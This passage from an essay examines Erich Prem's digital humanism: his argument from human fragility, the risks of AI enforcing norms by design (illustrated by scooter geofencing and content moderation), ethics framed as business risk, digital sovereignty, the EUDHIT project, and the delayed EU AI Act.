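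None of this affects the claim about value. If people are ends in themselves, their worth does not depend on being useful, so a machine that did everything better would not reduce it. A translator who loses her work to a machine loses her income, but she deserves as much respect as before.

Someone can expect a super-AI without welcoming it. *Perspectives* includes a chapter on the problem of control by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. If Prem is right that a world without a place for humans would be bad, digital humanists have more reason to work on preventing it as it becomes more likely.

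### The argument from fragility

In his 2026 lecture *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, Prem returned to digital humanism in light of generative AI. He thought the manifesto's diagnosis was still largely valid, which surprised him because the text was written before such systems existed. Most of the lecture surveys ethical theories, none of which he expected to yield one correct design. For example, adding up consequences is difficult when nobody can foresee them all, and it may justify harming a minority to benefit the majority.

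Prem himself emphasized care. Humans are fragile, so they depend on one another, and Prem derived society, cooperation and a duty of care from this dependence. In his view, fragility is therefore "not an error" for engineers to correct. He concluded that digital technology has to protect people as they are rather than as they might be.

To get from dependence to duty, we need a further premise, that those who can help someone in need ought to do so, which few people would reject. It is harder to get from that duty to a case against transhumanism. Someone caring for a child with polio would much rather have vaccinated the child, so a duty of care often gives us reason to make people less fragile. A transhumanist could accept everything Prem says about care and propose making people even less fragile than vaccines do.

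The argument works better as a demand on designers. A chatbot that is safe only for people who are never lonely or gullible is not safe, because many of its users will be one or the other. Designers cannot excuse the harm by saying that a tougher person would have been unharmed. This holds however capable the machines become, and it matters more as they get better at persuading people.

Prem also uses fragility to describe people in a way that does more than contrast them with machines, which he had not done in 2024. The idea recalls the enactivists' contrast between the tick and the robot. But all animals are fragile, including ticks, so the argument does not give humans the special place that humanists have traditionally claimed for them, though a critical post-humanist may see that as an advantage.

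## What does he ask of designers, companies and European policy?

A designer who takes Prem's duty of care seriously might build machines that stop people from doing harm. Prem sees a danger in this. His November 2023 lecture, "Good AI Versus the Totalitarian Enforcement of Norms", dealt with the "totalitarian tendencies of AI-based norm enforcement" (OFAI, 2023). People can usually break a law and take the consequences, but a machine can make breaking it impossible for everybody at once. A good rule may have bad effects when nobody can make an exception to it.

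### From advice to enforcement

In his 2026 lecture, Prem arranged a designer's options on a scale that runs from leaving people complete autonomy, through shared responsibility, guidance, persuasion and paternalism, to having the system enforce a rule. He illustrated it with two ways of dealing with e-scooters on pavements. One scooter detects that it is on the pavement and alerts the rider, which its makers call a nudge. The other uses "highly accurate geofencing", a digital map of zones, to control the rider's speed.

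The alert leaves the decision to the rider, who can ignore it. The speed control does more for pedestrians, because it also works on riders who don't care about them. It needs no police and treats every rider alike. But the rider can no longer make an exception. If a car comes up fast from behind and the empty pavement is the only way out, the scooter still slows down, even though a police officer who saw the rider swerve would probably overlook it and a court could accept the excuse. If the scooter's measured position is off by two metres, it may also slow down while still on the road, with traffic behind it.

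It is also unclear whose rule this is. A city council may have banned riding on the pavement, but somebody at the company chose the speed, drew the zones and decided how much error to tolerate. Voters have no say over those choices, even though they can remove the council. And if nobody can break the rule, no rider will be brought before a judge who might examine it. Prem argues more generally that digitalisation moves power from the person to designers, organisations, the state and even hackers.

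There is still a good case for enforcement. The pedestrians never agreed to the risk, and a rider's autonomy does not include a right to endanger them. Many countries require speed limiters in lorries, and railways use systems that brake a train when the driver passes a red signal. Few people regard these as totalitarian. Enforcement by design can even be less intrusive than a fine, since a speed limiter works without the rider's name.

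Prem also accepts enforcement. He describes the digital humanist position as human autonomy plus democracy, and his 2024 paper called for state authorities to enforce democratically made rules everywhere. His worry must then be about rules that companies make, or about enforcement that leaves people no way out. The second seems more serious, because a majority can also vote for a bad rule. Enforcement by design is easiest to defend when the harm to others is grave and a mistaken intervention does little harm. Slowing scooters to walking pace in a crowded pedestrian zone meets that test, but cutting the motor on a busy road does not.

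Designers can also move along the scale without forbidding anything. *Ethical and Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism* (2025), Prem's slides for a summer school, starts with insurers who charge young drivers more. An insurer might next offer young men a discount for not driving at night, and install a device to check. Finally, the car might propose a safer route and add a fee if the driver declines it. Prem asked whether these are questions of ethics or of politics. The fee in effect forbids drivers who can't afford it from declining the route, while rich drivers can still treat the route as advice.

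Prem wants answers worked out for standard situations, as in medicine, and does not offer designers a single rule. These situations include school admission, credit rating and news recommendation, and the answers should draw on how people handled them before computers. Even the use of affirmative action depends on the situation. It may suit university admissions, but nobody should relax the tests for a pilot's licence, so women who want to become pilots need a different kind of help.

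### Moderating what people write

Online platforms enforce norms on a much larger scale than scooter companies. In *A Brave New World of Mediated Online Discourse* (2022), Prem asked whether AI can manage discussion on social networks. In *On Algorithmic Content Moderation* (2024), Prem and Krenn describe the usual method, in which a classifier assigns predefined labels to individual posts. Platforms can check posts before or after they appear. Checking beforehand is closer to the enforcement end of Prem's scale, because other users never learn that a blocked post existed and so can't argue about it.

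In his 2025 slides, Prem uses Caravaggio's painting of a naked Cupid to show what such labels can miss. A filter that treats all nudity as pornography will remove it. Prem calls this way of judging an "extension ethics", because it relies entirely on outward, formal criteria, and a picture never shows anyone's intentions. This is a good argument against crude filters but a weaker one against automation itself, because human moderators also have to infer intentions from context, which current AI models can take into account too.

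*Freedom of Expression in the Digital Public Sphere*, a policy brief by Cowls, Darius, Prem and colleagues, provides some evidence on what happens when a platform relies more on algorithms. It uses YouTube's figures from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many human moderators could not work from the office. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second. Users appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 24.7% to 49.4%. That works out at about 41,000 restored videos in the first quarter and 160,000 in the second.

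Cowls and colleagues concluded that the algorithms performed worse than human moderators, and a YouTube representative confirmed this. The figures don't show how much worse, because few users appealed and YouTube may have chosen to remove more of the doubtful videos while it was short of staff. The brief also describes moderation systems as unable to analyse memes properly, which is no longer true of the best models.

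The brief also puts part of the blame on legislators. Germany's NetzDG law at the time exposed platforms to fines of up to €50 million over illegal posts but no penalty for deleting legal ones, which gave them a reason to delete too much. A democratic law can therefore lead to the kind of enforcement that worries Prem, even though a company does the deleting. Cowls and colleagues proposed that platforms publish regular reports, assess their effects on fundamental rights and give users an effective way to complain. They also wanted an ombudsperson to supervise freedom of expression online. The EU's Digital Services Act has since introduced reporting and complaint duties, but no such ombudsperson.

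### Ethics as a business risk

Prem presents ethical problems to companies as commercial problems. His 2025 slides list how the public is likely to react to each problem, how this could harm the firm and what the firm can do about it. Biased software, for instance, leads to distrust and complaints, which give the firm a bad reputation. The firm can reduce the risk by testing its software, informing users and following industry standards. Prem also advises firms to prepare for incidents they fail to prevent, for example by taking out insurance or keeping an older system to switch back to.

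This gives managers a reason to act even if they have no interest in ethics. But it covers only harm that comes back to the firm. An applicant rejected by a biased program usually doesn't find out why, so she doesn't complain, and the firm risks little. Prem also lists the firm's own concentration of power as a risk, and his remedy is to build a relationship with the regulator. He adds that contacts with policymakers can help "to steer regulation". This is ordinary advice from a consultant, but it fits badly with the digital humanist aim of limiting the power of large companies.

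Prem finds a higher standard in the drug and aviation industries. Drug makers undergo frequent audits, and a firm that ignores the findings endangers its business. In aviation, staff can report mistakes in confidence, and an investigation can lead to planes being grounded. Firms in these industries face consequences for the harm they cause, largely because of the law. AI companies will have the same incentive to avoid harm only if similar laws are passed and enforced.

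### Sovereignty, public money and human decisions

Prem's policy views start from the claim that "technology is not a destiny". In his 2024 paper he objected that digital technology had shifted power without prior discussion or a vote, and that large companies now compete with states for power. One response is digital sovereignty, the capacity of a state or region to make its own decisions about the digital technology it depends on. For example, a ministry that keeps all its files in a foreign company's cloud may have to accept a price increase, and may be unable to keep working if the foreign government orders the company to end the service.

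Prem treats sovereignty mainly as a subject on which political scientists, engineers and lawyers should work together. In the paper, he does not say what Europe should build, buy or prohibit, or discuss how a state's sovereignty relates to its citizens' autonomy. A state can gain sovereignty without its citizens gaining autonomy, since a geofence controls the rider just as much whether it runs on European or American servers.

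Prem thought monopoly law was not enough to deal with platforms. One reason was Staab's idea of companies that own markets. Another was marketing power, since a company that charges its users nothing can still strongly influence which products they hear about.

He also suggests that technology for democracy and human rights will "perhaps" need public investment, because private companies have to think about commercial success. This is plausible for things nobody can sell at a profit, such as an ad-free forum where residents discuss a local plan. But eutema earns income from research-policy work of the kind he recommends, so he is not a disinterested judge of how much public money is needed.

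Prem is more reserved about a right to a human decision. He reports that others have proposed making it a human right, but he does not develop the idea. EU data protection law already gives people a limited right to avoid purely automated decisions with serious effects. A broader right would help people whose circumstances the software does not fit, but it would achieve little if the human approved whatever the software suggested. Some people may prefer the machine where it makes fewer mistakes, and they could still choose it because no one would have to use the right. The scooter rider could not use such a right in time to avoid the car, but could demand afterwards that a person review the map.

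### From a roadmap to an EU project

In March 2022 Prem moderated a workshop session with Lynda Hardman and Paul Timmers on a roadmap for digital humanism, according to TU Wien's programme. The outcome was the 13-page *Research, Innovation, and Education Roadmap for Digital Humanism*, edited by Prem, Hardman and colleagues (2022) and supported by two Viennese funding bodies. It gives strategic guidelines for the three areas in its title. Prem referred to the roadmap in 2024 when he called for both basic and applied research. His own list of topics included the nature of privacy and digital power, and tools that would give people control of recommender systems.

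The larger European Digital Humanism Initiative (EUDHIT) runs from May 2025 to October 2027, according to KInIT, a Slovak research institute taking part in it. Prem lists twelve organisations, starting with eutema and including TU Wien, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the International Labour Organization. The EU's official record, CORDIS's *Promoting digital humanism principles for an inclusive society*, lists the coordinator as a small or medium-sized company in Vienna's seventh district, very probably eutema.

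The European Commission offered a single grant of €1.5 million in its call for proposals, *Digital Humanism*. It funded one of the 23 proposals it received, with a threshold of 14.5 points out of 15. Split equally, the grant would give each of the twelve partners €50,000 a year, which is enough for meetings and reports but not for building an alternative to a large platform. The grant is also meant for coordination and support, so the project is unlikely to supply the technical alternatives that Prem had found lacking in digital humanism.

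Prem's list of key outputs includes a simple version of the manifesto, online seminars, success stories, and a report on generative AI and critical thinking. It also includes an investment framework, an analysis of gaps in EU policy, and indicators for measuring digital humanism in states and organisations. The Commission wanted indicators partly for its 2026 review of the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital targets. Their usefulness depends heavily on what they measure, because a state could score well for the number of its ethics courses while an algorithm in its welfare office wrongly cut people's benefits.

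Matúš Mesarčík, who co-wrote the assessment of the EU's AI Act against Prem's five principles, is on the project team listed on KInIT's *EUDHIT* page. The assessment so far shows that colleagues can use the principles, but not that outsiders want to.

### Where the EU's AI rules stand

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps select job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. In his 2025 slides, Prem noted "a lot of critique from legal scholars", whose objections included the law's definitions and its reliance on companies' internal reporting.

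The Digital Humanism Initiative was much less reserved that same month. Its statement *In Defense of Dignity and Independence* defended the AI Act and three other EU digital laws against pressure from the US government. The group had also petitioned the European Parliament, whose petitions committee discussed the matter in July 2025 and kept the petition open. The statement does not name Prem, so it is evidence of the group's position and not of his view on each point. The group calls the argument that regulation hinders innovation "demonstrably false". This is too strong, because a small firm that has to document its training data has less time to improve its product, even if the documentation is worth having.

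The EU has since delayed part of the law. In November 2025 the Digital Humanism Initiative announced in its *News, Events, and Highlights* a lecture by Marc Rotenberg on whether the planned changes were "simplification, or a roll-back of core digital rights". The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the first high-risk duties were due. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in products such as lifts and toys. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, were not delayed in this way, and The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now fine their providers.

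Prem does not seem to have commented publicly on the delay, and the slides for his July 2026 lecture do not mention it. The delay weakens his case to companies for now. An employer with a biased hiring program must still obey discrimination law, but a rejected applicant would first have to suspect the bias, and until December 2027 the AI Act will not require the records that could help prove it.
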